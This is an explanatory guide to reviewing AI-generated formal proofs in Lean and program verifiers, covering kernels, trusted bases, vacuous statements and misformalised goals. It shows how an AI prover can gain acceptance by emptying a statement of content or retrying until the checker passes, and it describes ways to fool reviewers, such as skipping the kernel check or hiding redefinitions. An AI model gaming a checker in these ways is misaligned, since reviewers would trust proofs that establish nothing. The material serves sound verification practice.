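# Reviewing AI-generated formal proofs: telling real assurance from apparent success

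## What an accepted formal proof establishes

A formal proof is a mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step, down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025), provide a formal language for writing statements and proofs, and a checker that accepts or rejects the result. Related tools do the same for software, where the statement describes how a program must behave.

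Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand, which was slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, consisting of 13 million lines of Lean that its AI generated in 11 days. No reviewer reads a proof that long, so people rely on the checker's acceptance and need to know exactly what it establishes.

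### One theorem, from source text to verdict

The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* introduces tactics with a small theorem. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```
theorem test (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ (q ∧ p) := by
  refine And.intro hp ?_
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

Lean accepts the theorem `test`. `Prop` is Lean's name for propositions and `∧` means "and", so the acceptance shows only that for any two propositions p and q, if p holds and q holds, then "p and q and p" holds. The theorem's name doesn't affect what is proved, and Lean would still accept the theorem if a user renamed it `riemann_hypothesis`.

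Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the formal language rather than the claim a person has in mind. Lean's elaborator first translates this text into a more basic internal language. Its output here is `∀ (p q : Prop), p → q → p ∧ q ∧ p`, where the arrows mean "implies" and Lean omits unnecessary parentheses.

The lines after `by` are tactics. A tactic is a program that builds proof steps automatically. `And.intro` is the rule that makes a proof of "a and b" out of a proof of a and a proof of b. The conclusion is p ∧ (q ∧ p), so once the first tactic has supplied `hp`, the assumed proof of p, one goal remains: q ∧ p. The second tactic closes it with `hq` and `hp`. Together they produce a proof term, which Lean prints on request:

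```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each and returns the required proof. The angle brackets stand for uses of `And.intro`.

The kernel runs only at this point. It is the small part of the proof assistant that checks finished proofs, and the assistant's verdict depends on it. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. Here the inner pair has type q ∧ p, and the outer pair has type p ∧ (q ∧ p). The whole function therefore has the type that the elaborator produced from the statement, and the kernel accepts the proof.

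Suppose a bug in a tactic had put the two inner proofs in the wrong order, giving `⟨hp, ⟨hp, hq⟩⟩`. The kernel would have computed p ∧ (p ∧ q) and rejected the proof because this differs from the statement. An ordinary bug in a tactic therefore only wastes the user's time. The Rocq manual notes that users can install elaborate tactics from outside without worrying about bugs in them, because the kernel checks the output. Specialists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. *Certified Programming with Dependent Types*, a textbook by Adam Chlipala, explains that to believe a result, a reader needs to rely only on the small checker at the end, however complicated the search for the proof was.

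The protection has three limits. It covers only the proof, so if the elaborator turns the source text into a statement the user did not expect, the kernel checks a proof of that statement. It depends on the tactic producing a complete proof term, which tactics that use native evaluation (running compiled code and trusting the answer) do not do. It also covers only accidental errors, because a tactic is a program with unrestricted access to the machine, and one written to defeat the check can do things that an accidental error would not.

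Proofs can also rest on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The theorem above uses none. Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, which the Lean language reference lists: logically equivalent propositions are equal; given only that a type has an element, one can be chosen; and related elements become equal in a quotient (the construction that makes 1/2 and 2/4 the same fraction). Users can declare further axioms, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from them.

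The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel, reproduces a list of its contents by Mario Carneiro, a founder of Lean's mathematical library Mathlib. The list includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the elaborator's translation, and the hardware and operating system it all runs on. Running a verified Lean program, as well as believing a theorem about it, also requires trusting the Lean compiler and the C compiler it uses. Tactics are not on the list because the kernel checks what they produce.

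### Programs: Dafny and Verus

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, work differently. The programmer writes a specification, the formal statement of what a piece of code must do. It usually has preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which describe the results. According to *Lecture 25*, a set of university course notes, Dafny turns the code, specification and proof hints into one big formula and uses a solver to check whether that formula is always true. The solver is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides formulas about numbers, arrays and the like without human help. Both tools normally use an SMT solver named Z3.

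The Verus guide builds up an example, a function that multiplies a number by eight. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```
fn octuple(x1: i8) -> (x8: i8)
    requires -16 <= x1 <= 15,
    ensures x8 == x1 * 8,
{
    let x2 = x1 + x1;
    let x4 = x2 + x2;
    x4 + x4
}
```

The type `i8` holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. Without the `requires` line, Verus reports a possible overflow, since an input of 100 would give 200 at the first addition. To find out which inputs are safe, Verus works backwards from the end of the function. This technique is called weakest preconditions, and *Verus* (2023), the tool's original paper, describes it as standard. The last line is correct if x4 + x4 fits into the type and equals 8·x1. Substituting x2 + x2 for x4, and x1 + x1 for x2, turns the equation into 8·x1 = 8·x1, which always holds. The size limit becomes −128 ≤ 8·x1 ≤ 127, which for whole numbers means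 −16 ≤ x1 ≤ 15. (The two earlier additions give looser limits.) The precondition allows exactly this range, so the formula "precondition implies safe and correct result" is always true, and the solver confirms it.

When Verus checks code that calls `octuple`, it relies only on the function's specification. Before the guide adds the `ensures` line, Verus cannot prove that `octuple(10)` equals 80, although it does. Relying only on specifications keeps verification manageable, because Verus can check each function separately. It also means that an accepted proof does not establish any property missing from the specification.

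When Verus finishes, it prints a line such as "verification results:: 1 verified, 0 errors". *VeruSteer* (2026) explains that the line counts proof obligations and errors, and that a program verifies when there are no errors. The line does not show whether the specification was demanding or trivial. In ordinary use, no small kernel rechecks the solver's answer. The trusted base includes both the translation into formulas and the solver, which makes it much larger than Lean's for a mathematical theorem.

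### The assurance argument

The argument from "the checker accepted this" to "the intended claim is true" has five premises, the last of which applies only to software.

1. The formal statement has real content, and its meaning is the intended one. If this fails, the checker has accepted a correct proof of some other claim, or of a claim that holds only because it is empty.
2. The submitted file proves exactly that statement. If this fails, the reviewer has approved one theorem and the checker has accepted another, perhaps a special case or a lookalike with altered definitions.
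3. The proof uses only acceptable assumptions. If this fails, the result holds only on condition that some extra axiom is true, and in the worst case that axiom is the conclusion itself.
4. The checker accepts only valid proofs, and somebody ran it on the untampered proof. If this fails, the checker can report success for a falsehood, as happened in July 2026 when, according to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, a bug let Lean's kernel accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.
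5. For software, the thing verified is the thing that runs. If this fails, the proof describes source code or a model, while the program on the machine does something else.

If a premise fails, acceptance of the formal proof does not support the intended theorem. The theorem may well still be true, and may even have a good proof on paper.

Lean's own checks cover premises 2 to 4 to different degrees, and the Lean reference manual lists them in order of strictness. The editor shows a pair of blue ticks beside a theorem to indicate that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks appear even when the theorem depends on a lemma with a gap in its proof, marked by the keyword `sorry`. Lean treats each `sorry` as the use of a special axiom, so the command `#print axioms` exposes these gaps by listing every axiom on which the theorem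 depends, directly or through other results. A separate tool, lean4checker, replays stored proofs through the kernel and so catches theorems that a program added to Lean's records unchecked.

The strictest tool is comparator. The reviewer's side writes a trusted challenge file that contains the exact statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do little harm, and exports the proof to be checked outside it. It then checks that the submission's statement matches the one in the challenge file, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every kernel the reviewer has selected accepts it. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one.

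After all this, a reviewer must still trust Lean's logic and comparator with its sandbox, and assume that the kernels do not all share a bug. People who verify software accept similar assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* takes for granted that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant is correct on this particular proof. It rates a failure of either as very unlikely. It is more guarded about premise 5, and grants that even with a mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Verified programs also tend to run alongside unverified code. The `octuple` example prints its answer through a function whose body the programmer has told Verus to ignore. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* notes that, in general, correctness then depends on such assumptions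 as well as on verification.

Premise 1 is different, because none of these tools can check a statement against what a person had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years on his blog Xena, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include zero, however, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. A sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement, so this mistake could not end in an accepted proof. But the kernel can accept a proof of a misstatement that happens to be true and is easier to prove than the intended theorem.

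Buzzard also points out that a paper's Lean code may not state its main theorem, which no checker is meant to detect. Of the 290 or so mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who took "comes with a Lean proof" to mean "the main theorem has a Lean proof" would have been wrong for about one result in eight.

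How much work premise 1 requires of the reviewer is open to dispute. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that formal proof makes human oversight practical. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long but its statement is short, so a person can check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel. He adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. This division of labour is sound, but Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable case because anyone who knows school algebra can understand its statement. Buzzard gives a contrasting example from geometry, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The reviewer would have to check those definitions too, since an error in any that matters would change the statement.

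### Honest and malicious proofs

How much evidence the premises need depends on where a proof comes from. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but it contains no code that clearly serves only to get around the system. The manual's example of such code is `debug.skipKernelTC`, an option that makes Lean skip the kernel's check. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category.

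That would go beyond the evidence as a description of how AI systems usually behave. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. It is easier to defend as a rule for handling files, because a reviewer who has not read a file cannot tell which kind it is. A system may also find a loophole without any intent to deceive, by trying variants until the checker accepts one.

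The manual is less clear about when to use comparator. It advises using comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, which under the manual's definition includes every unreviewed AI proof. Elsewhere it reserves comparator for high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI". The stricter reading fits the definition better. Its main drawback is that somebody must write the challenge file and vouch for everything the file imports.

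If a file is honest, the blue ticks and a clean list of axioms nearly settle premises 2 to 4, because we can rely on the author's good faith for the rest. We can't do that with a malicious file. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives two examples of logically flawless input that can still fool a human reader. An author can redefine a notion deep in the imports, where no referee will look, or hide a changed definition behind a character that looks like a familiar one. Even compiling the file is risky, because its code can take over the machine, and no later check on that machine can then be trusted. Buzzard put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before he tried to compile it.

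An author's good faith supports premise 1 much less. An honest author can still write a formal statement that differs from the theorem they had in mind, or one whose assumptions nothing can satisfy, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of either.

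## Vacuous statements: true without saying anything

Many theorems have the form "everything that meets these assumptions also has this property". If nothing meets the assumptions, such a theorem is true whatever the property is, because no counterexample can exist. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of the problem sets on which researchers test AI provers, give a minimal example:

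```
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : P x
```

A user can prove that every integer that is both negative and positive has property P, even if no integer has P, because no integer is both negative and positive. The kernel is right to accept the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction, but the user learns nothing about P.

### Forms of vacuity

A statement is vacuous if it holds only because its assumptions cannot be met or because its conclusion has no content. The theorem `broken` is vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other. A claim about every element of an empty type is also vacuous. For example, `Fin n` is Lean's type of natural numbers below n, so `Fin 0` has no elements, and any claim about all of its elements is true. An impossible condition can be harder to spot in a type than in an assumption, because a type's definition can bundle an object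 with many conditions while only the type's name appears in the theorem.

A conclusion has no content if it is a tautology, true whatever the mathematical terms in the problem mean. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems translate the 1,966 exercises of an algebra textbook into Lean statements. They warn that Lean accepts statements whose conclusion is just `True`, or asserts only that there is some object for which `True` holds. An AI judge rated between 1.3% and 20.2% of each system's output as vacuous. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the judge's ratings were not calibrated against experts and none of the six systems is a current frontier model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5, retried until Lean accepted its statement or its budget ran out. It produced vacuous statements about twice as often as a single attempt by GPT-5 (4.6% against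 2.2%). We would expect this if removing a statement's content is one way to get Lean to accept it. However, the agent also produced more faithful statements than the single attempt.

A condition can also go unused. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues includes a formalised olympiad problem that introduces a number n and never mentions it again. An unused condition is a warning sign, because the author presumably had a reason to include it. But it doesn't make a theorem vacuous by itself, since the theorem may hold more generally than its author claimed.

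A theorem can be easy to prove without being vacuous. The theorem `test` from the previous section has a two-line proof, but its assumptions, p and q, can both be true, and its conclusion is false if either one is false.

A vacuous statement is also different from a weak one. One formal version of a 1983 olympiad problem contains an inequality about the sides of a triangle but omits the second half of the task, determining when equality occurs. A proof of it establishes less than the problem asks, but still establishes something about every triangle. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, suggest comparing statements by what they imply and what implies them. A weak statement has fewer consequences than the intended one, and a vacuous statement has no consequences that couldn't be proved without it. In principle, this method cannot distinguish between theorems, because any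 two proved theorems imply each other. It can still do so in practice because each implication gets at most 30 seconds of automatic proof search, so only easy implications count.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a hard case

The definition runs into trouble with theorems that deny that something exists. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written like this:

```
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
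    (hn : n ≥ 3) (h : a^n + b^n = c^n) : False
```

This means that if such numbers existed, we would have a contradiction. The theorem is precisely that nothing can meet all five assumptions together, so a test that checks only whether the assumptions contradict each other would reject one of the most famous theorems in mathematics as vacuous.

The theorem looks better with the conclusion `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, but Lean defines "not A" as "A implies False", so the two versions are the same statement once that definition is unfolded.

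`flt` differs from `broken` in the role each assumption plays in the intended claim. The first four assumptions of `flt` are background, describing the numbers the theorem is about. The fifth is the supposition that the theorem refutes. The background can be satisfied, for instance by a = b = c = 1 and n = 3, so the theorem isn't vacuous. If the author had also assumed n < 3 by mistake, the background would be contradictory and the theorem would be vacuous. A reviewer therefore has to separate the background from the supposition, then check whether the background alone can be satisfied. No tool can make this distinction from the logical form alone, because it depends on what the author meant.

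### A contradiction in CombiBench

CombiBench is a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a flaw in an early version that is much easier to overlook than the one in `broken`. The flaw is in a problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns an endless word in the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the endless word. The task is to prove that at least n nonempty finite words are ubiquitous.

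The formal version represents the endless word as a function W that assigns one of two letters to each integer position. The assumption `hW` is that N is a period, meaning that shifting the word by N places leaves it unchanged. The assumption `hW'` is supposed to make N the smallest period by requiring that no natural number N' below N is a period. But zero is a natural number below N, and shifting any word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so `hW'` is false for every word.

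To expose this, a reviewer can keep the assumptions, replace the conclusion with `False`, and prove the result. Slightly adapted from the audit, the proof reads:

```
example (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ) (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
    (hW : Function.Periodic W N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N') : False := by
  have h0 : 0 < N := Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN
  have h1 : ¬Function.Periodic W 0 := hW' 0 h0
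  have h2 : Function.Periodic W 0 := by simp
  exact h1 h2
```

N is greater than 2ⁿ, so it is positive (`h0`). Applying `hW'` to zero then shows that zero is not a period (`h1`), but Lean's simplifier proves that it is (`h2`). The last line derives a contradiction from `h1` and `h2`.

Since everything follows from `False`, the same few lines also prove the original theorem. The audit includes a model-generated proof that works this way and contains no combinatorics. Requiring `0 < N'` in `hW'` fixes the statement by excluding zero, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

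### Testing for vacuity

**Proving False from the assumptions** exposed the CombiBench problem. If the test succeeds on the background assumptions, it proves that they are contradictory. If it fails, the reviewer learns little, because there may still be a contradiction that is hard to find. The audit's automatic checker tries standard tactics for simplification and linear arithmetic, which are enough to find the contradiction in `broken` but not one that takes real mathematics to derive.

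If a theorem's assumptions are contradictory, a submitted proof may already contain the contradiction. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, replace the theorem's goal with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the goal, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. They built this check after an error in their formal version of an online reference work on mathematical functions. One formula had two assumptions about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, one on their completeness and one on their order, that could not both hold. An AI judge had compared an English back-translation of the statement with the original and found it faithful. The error was found only when someone reviewed the proof.

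The placeholder check also has gaps. A proof of a vacuous statement doesn't have to use the contradiction, and a proof that starts by rearranging the goal may stop compiling for that reason alone.

**A reviewer can show that a statement isn't vacuous by finding an object that meets its assumptions.** For the corrected CombiBench problem with n = 1 and N = 3, the word that repeats aab forever works because its smallest period is 3, which is greater than 2¹. The conclusion also holds in this example, since the one-letter word a is ubiquitous because aa, ab and ba all appear.

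A Lean-checked example proves that the assumptions are consistent, but the example may be degenerate. Another problem in the audit concerns numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, with the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁ again. The formal version requires all n + 1 terms to increase strictly and the last to equal the first. The audit classes these premises as contradictory, and for every n ≥ 1 they are. But when n = 0, the sequence has a single term and meets both conditions. A reviewer who accepted that example would pass a statement that is vacuous in every case of interest.

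Sometimes no example is available. Mathematicians have proved many properties of odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) without knowing whether any exist. Those theorems aren't defective, so the lack of an example is a reason to examine a statement more closely, but it doesn't prove that the statement is defective.

A reviewer can **delete or negate an assumption** to test whether it matters. If the proof still compiles without the assumption, the proof didn't need it. The CombiBench proof above never uses `hW`. A theorem about periodic words should worry a reviewer if its proof doesn't need the word to be periodic, even if the reviewer hasn't noticed the problem with zero. Negating an assumption is a further test. If the conclusion follows both from the assumption and from its negation, the assumption makes no difference to whether the conclusion is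 true.

This test produces more false alarms, because many idle assumptions are harmless. It can also make an unnecessary assumption look necessary, since one proof may break without it while a different proof would still work. A counterexample to the theorem without the assumption is better evidence that the assumption matters. For example, 3² + 4² = 5² shows that Fermat's Last Theorem needs n ≥ 3. The test can also mislead when two assumptions are equivalent. If a theorem assumes both b > 0 and b ≠ 0 for a natural number b, each looks idle when deleted alone, although the theorem may fail if both are deleted.

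**A reviewer can try to prove the conclusion with no assumptions.** Mei and Douglas check whether trivial proof methods, such as `rfl`, close the goal. `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing. This check catches a conclusion like `True`, but it also flags 2 + 2 = 4, which is easy but not empty. It can miss an empty conclusion if the emptiness is hidden in a definition that the tactic does not unfold. Mei and Douglas made their checks strict on purpose, preferring to flag a correct statement rather than miss an incorrect one. That seems right as long as a person reviews what gets flagged.

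### Vacuity detection in hardware

Hardware engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s when they used model checkers, programs that explore the states a design can reach to determine whether a property holds. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", a property that holds for any design that never receives a request.

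In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published a way to detect such passes. They define a property as passing vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by anything without affecting the result. Nobody can try every replacement, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try `false`, or `true` if the part stands under an odd number of negations. That replacement makes the property hardest to satisfy, so if the property still passes, it would pass with any other replacement. In the example, the acknowledgement becomes something impossible, so the altered property can pass only if there are no requests. Replacing a Lean theorem's conclusion with `False` applies the same idea.

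The IBM group reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. Their method covered only a restricted class of properties and replaced one part of each. In 1999 Kupferman and Vardi extended vacuity detection to a much richer language and to every part of a formula.

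*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) measured how much the more thorough check finds by running 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 formulas that passed, 100 (about 21%) passed vacuously in some part. The IBM method, which applied to 411 of the 588, found only 34. The 21% is close to IBM's 20% partly by coincidence, since the two figures come from different methods and different kinds of designs. Vacuous passes were common in both sets of specifications, which specialists wrote with care, but neither figure is an estimate for AI-written Lean statements.

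The thorough check found real bugs in a floating-point multiplier on which the IBM method reported nothing. For one formula about valid inputs and outputs, 20 of 24 replacements still passed. The investigation turned up an input that the environment never set and an overflow that could corrupt the exponent. It also showed that the output was always valid, so the formula's conditions were unnecessary. In another model, of philosophers sharing chopsticks, the check only revealed that a formula had a shorter equivalent, which Purandare and Somenzi accept as noise. IBM's claim that vacuity always points to a real problem evidently does not hold for finer replacements. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman later proposed ranking the results because users found some highly informative and others meaningless.

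According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking has become a standard step in commercial model checkers. Making it standard for theorems is harder. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it is unclear how to define vacuity for a formula without a system meant to satisfy it, and a theorem has no such system. Also, a model checker can decide each altered formula automatically, whereas each altered Lean statement is a new theorem that may be as hard to prove or refute as the original.

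## Misformalised goals: when the formal statement is not the intended one

Fidelity is agreement in meaning between a formal statement and the intended claim. A misformalised goal is a formal statement that lacks fidelity. In the extreme case, the statement's assumptions contradict each other, so nothing of the intended claim is left. In other cases, the statement has content, but it is a different theorem or conjecture that only resembles the intended one.

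Formal statements can be worded differently and be equally faithful to the intended one. Mohammad and Sheikh point out that mathematicians who use different libraries will write the same sentence in different but equivalent ways. For instance, one might call a function continuous and another might call it continuous on the set of all points.

### Common errors

Many documented cases come from the problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed more than a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project publishes Lean statements of many of them, along with other open problems.

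A dropped assumption makes a statement too strong. In 1994 Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian refuted Erdős Problem 56 with a counterexample in which one parameter is 212. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev reports trying to formalise their argument with Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic. Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters like 2, because the written conjecture lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted.

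An added assumption makes a statement too weak. If a problem is about all real numbers but the formal version assumes x ≥ 0, the proof does not cover negative numbers.

An "if and only if" contains two claims, and a formal statement may keep only one. "n is even if and only if n² is even" becomes easier to prove if the author writes only `Even n → Even (n^2)`. Similarly, for the problem "find all real x with x² = x", a formal statement that 0 and 1 are solutions omits the claim that there are no others.

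The order of quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") also affects what a statement means. For every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than every whole number.

An author can also pick the wrong definition from the library. Erdős Problem 274 is about dividing a group (a set with an operation such as addition) into pieces of different sizes. The first formal version used Mathlib's definition of a partition. For subgroups, that definition requires only that the pieces together generate the whole group, not that every element belongs to one of them. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1.

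Some of Lean's own conventions change the meaning of familiar notation without any warning. Lean accepts all three of these:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns "junk values" where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, and division by zero gives zero. The statement that some real number has a reciprocal of zero is therefore provable in Lean, although it is false in ordinary mathematics.

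The type of a number can also change what a statement means. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the DeepMind project, gives the example of asking a solver to fill in the right-hand side of `1 / 2 * 2 = ?`. The answer is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. Unless the author fixes the type in advance, the solver's answer determines which of these questions was asked.

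Natural numbers in Lean include zero, which can make a definition wrong. The project originally defined a group as having polynomial growth if a certain count stays below C·nᵈ for every natural number n. At n = 0 the bound is zero whenever d is positive, but the count is 1, so no infinite group could qualify until a contributor restricted the condition to n > 0.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

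According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] reaches a largest value somewhere in that interval. In Lean, `Set.Icc a b` is the set of numbers from a to b inclusive. A faithful version reads:

```
theorem evt (a b : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b)) :
    ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc a b, f y ≤ f x
```

The conclusion is that the interval contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the interval.

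The statement becomes false if the author omits the assumption `hab`, which is an easy mistake because textbooks often don't state a ≤ b when they write [a, b]. If a = 1 and b = 0, `Set.Icc a b` is the empty set. Every function is continuous on the empty set, so the remaining assumption holds, but the conclusion fails because it requires a point x in that set.

Suppose instead that the author keeps every assumption but swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion:

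```
∀ y ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x may depend on y, so we can choose x = y. The whole proof is `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩`, and it uses neither continuity nor `hab`. The statement holds even for functions that have no largest value.

A third mistake, which may be harder to notice, is to formalise the extreme value theorem with the conclusion `∃ M, ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc a b, f y ≤ M`. This means only that f is bounded above on [a, b]. It omits the point of the theorem, that f attains a maximum there. The weaker statement is still a real theorem and its proof needs continuity, so deleting that assumption would not expose the problem.

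### What a finished proof rules out

If a reviewer receives one of these versions with a complete proof, it could be either of the two weak versions but not the one without `hab`, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. More generally, proof attempts tend to fail when an error has made the statement false or much harder, so misformalised goals that come with a complete proof tend to be easier than the intended ones.

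Searching many problems at once strengthens this effect. If someone runs a prover on a thousand open conjectures, the few it solves will include a disproportionate share of the misstated ones. DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof on the whole Formal Conjectures collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly reveals misformalisations.

If a system may prove either a conjecture or its negation, a formal statement that is false by accident produces an accepted refutation. Aristotle "refuted" Erdős Problem 480 because the formal statement required m ≠ 0 where its author meant n ≠ 0. A reviewer of a claimed counterexample should therefore worry that the formal statement is stronger than intended, rather than weaker, as with a proof.

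Unfaithful statements that survive a proof requirement lean towards easy ones more in some collections than in others. An audit of 100 statements from an early release of Formal Conjectures found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Four were unprovable as written, seven had shifted in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, and three were weaker than intended. Requiring a proof would have removed the first four, leaving ten unfaithful statements, three of them weaker than intended. That is a mild lean, in a collection whose contributions experts review. Half of the sample consisted of textbook facts, sanity checks and supporting lemmas, so the audit provides less evidence about research problems than its size suggests.

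The problem is worse in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in English and Lean that researchers have long used to test AI provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the English and Lean versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were unprovable, for reasons such as missing brackets or a wrong Mathlib function. Many more were simplified. Some omitted part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers. Others supplied the answer that a contestant would have to find.

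Ospanov and colleagues also measured how much this can inflate a success rate. One AI model translated the problems into Lean and another tried to prove the translations. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. When the team compared the theorems with the original competition problems and gave no credit for excessive simplifications, the rate fell to 49.2%. More than a third of the accepted proofs were therefore for something much easier than the original problem. After the team restored the competition wording, the two rates were 65.6% and 61.5%, which suggests that most of the simplification came from the benchmark rather than the translating model.

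Two repaired versions of miniF2F have been released. One restores the competition problems. The other corrects mistakes in the English and changes the Lean statements to match. But where a Lean statement supplied the answer, this version adds the answer to the English too, which makes the two match by changing the claim. That is fine for a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who wants a proof of the original claim.

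### Errors that start in the source

All these examples assume that the intended claim is clear and that the translator got it wrong. The Formal Conjectures project also found errors in the texts it was translating. Its taxonomy sorts 291 corrected misformalisations into three levels according to where the error arose:

| Level | Type of error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
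| Translation | Semantic | 103 | Forgetting that natural numbers include zero |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | Leaving out a hypothesis that the source gives |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" without saying so |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | A later text drops the words "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The question as posed has an unwanted trivial answer |

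The syntactic errors can be tiny. Erdős Problem 1054 is about whether the ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values as n increases. One misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed the question to whether the ratio is itself infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible because f(n) and n are both finite.

Problem 918 shows how an error can enter the literature. It concerns the number of colours needed to give neighbouring points of an infinite graph different colours. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and András Hajnal required that certain subgraphs need *at most* ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number. A 1969 paper by Erdős omitted "at most". Read literally, the later version requires exactly ℵ₀ colours and cannot be satisfied, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one.

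Translation errors make up 87% of the total, but the total counts only errors that people found and fixed. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the subject, but spotting an error in the source takes knowledge of the field, so the true share of source errors may well be higher than the 5% in the table.

Formalising a problem can also improve its original statement. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. Repeated attempts to write this in Lean showed that the problem needed more conditions. For example, if the (k−2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Bloom's website now includes the missing conditions.

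### Erdős Problem 124

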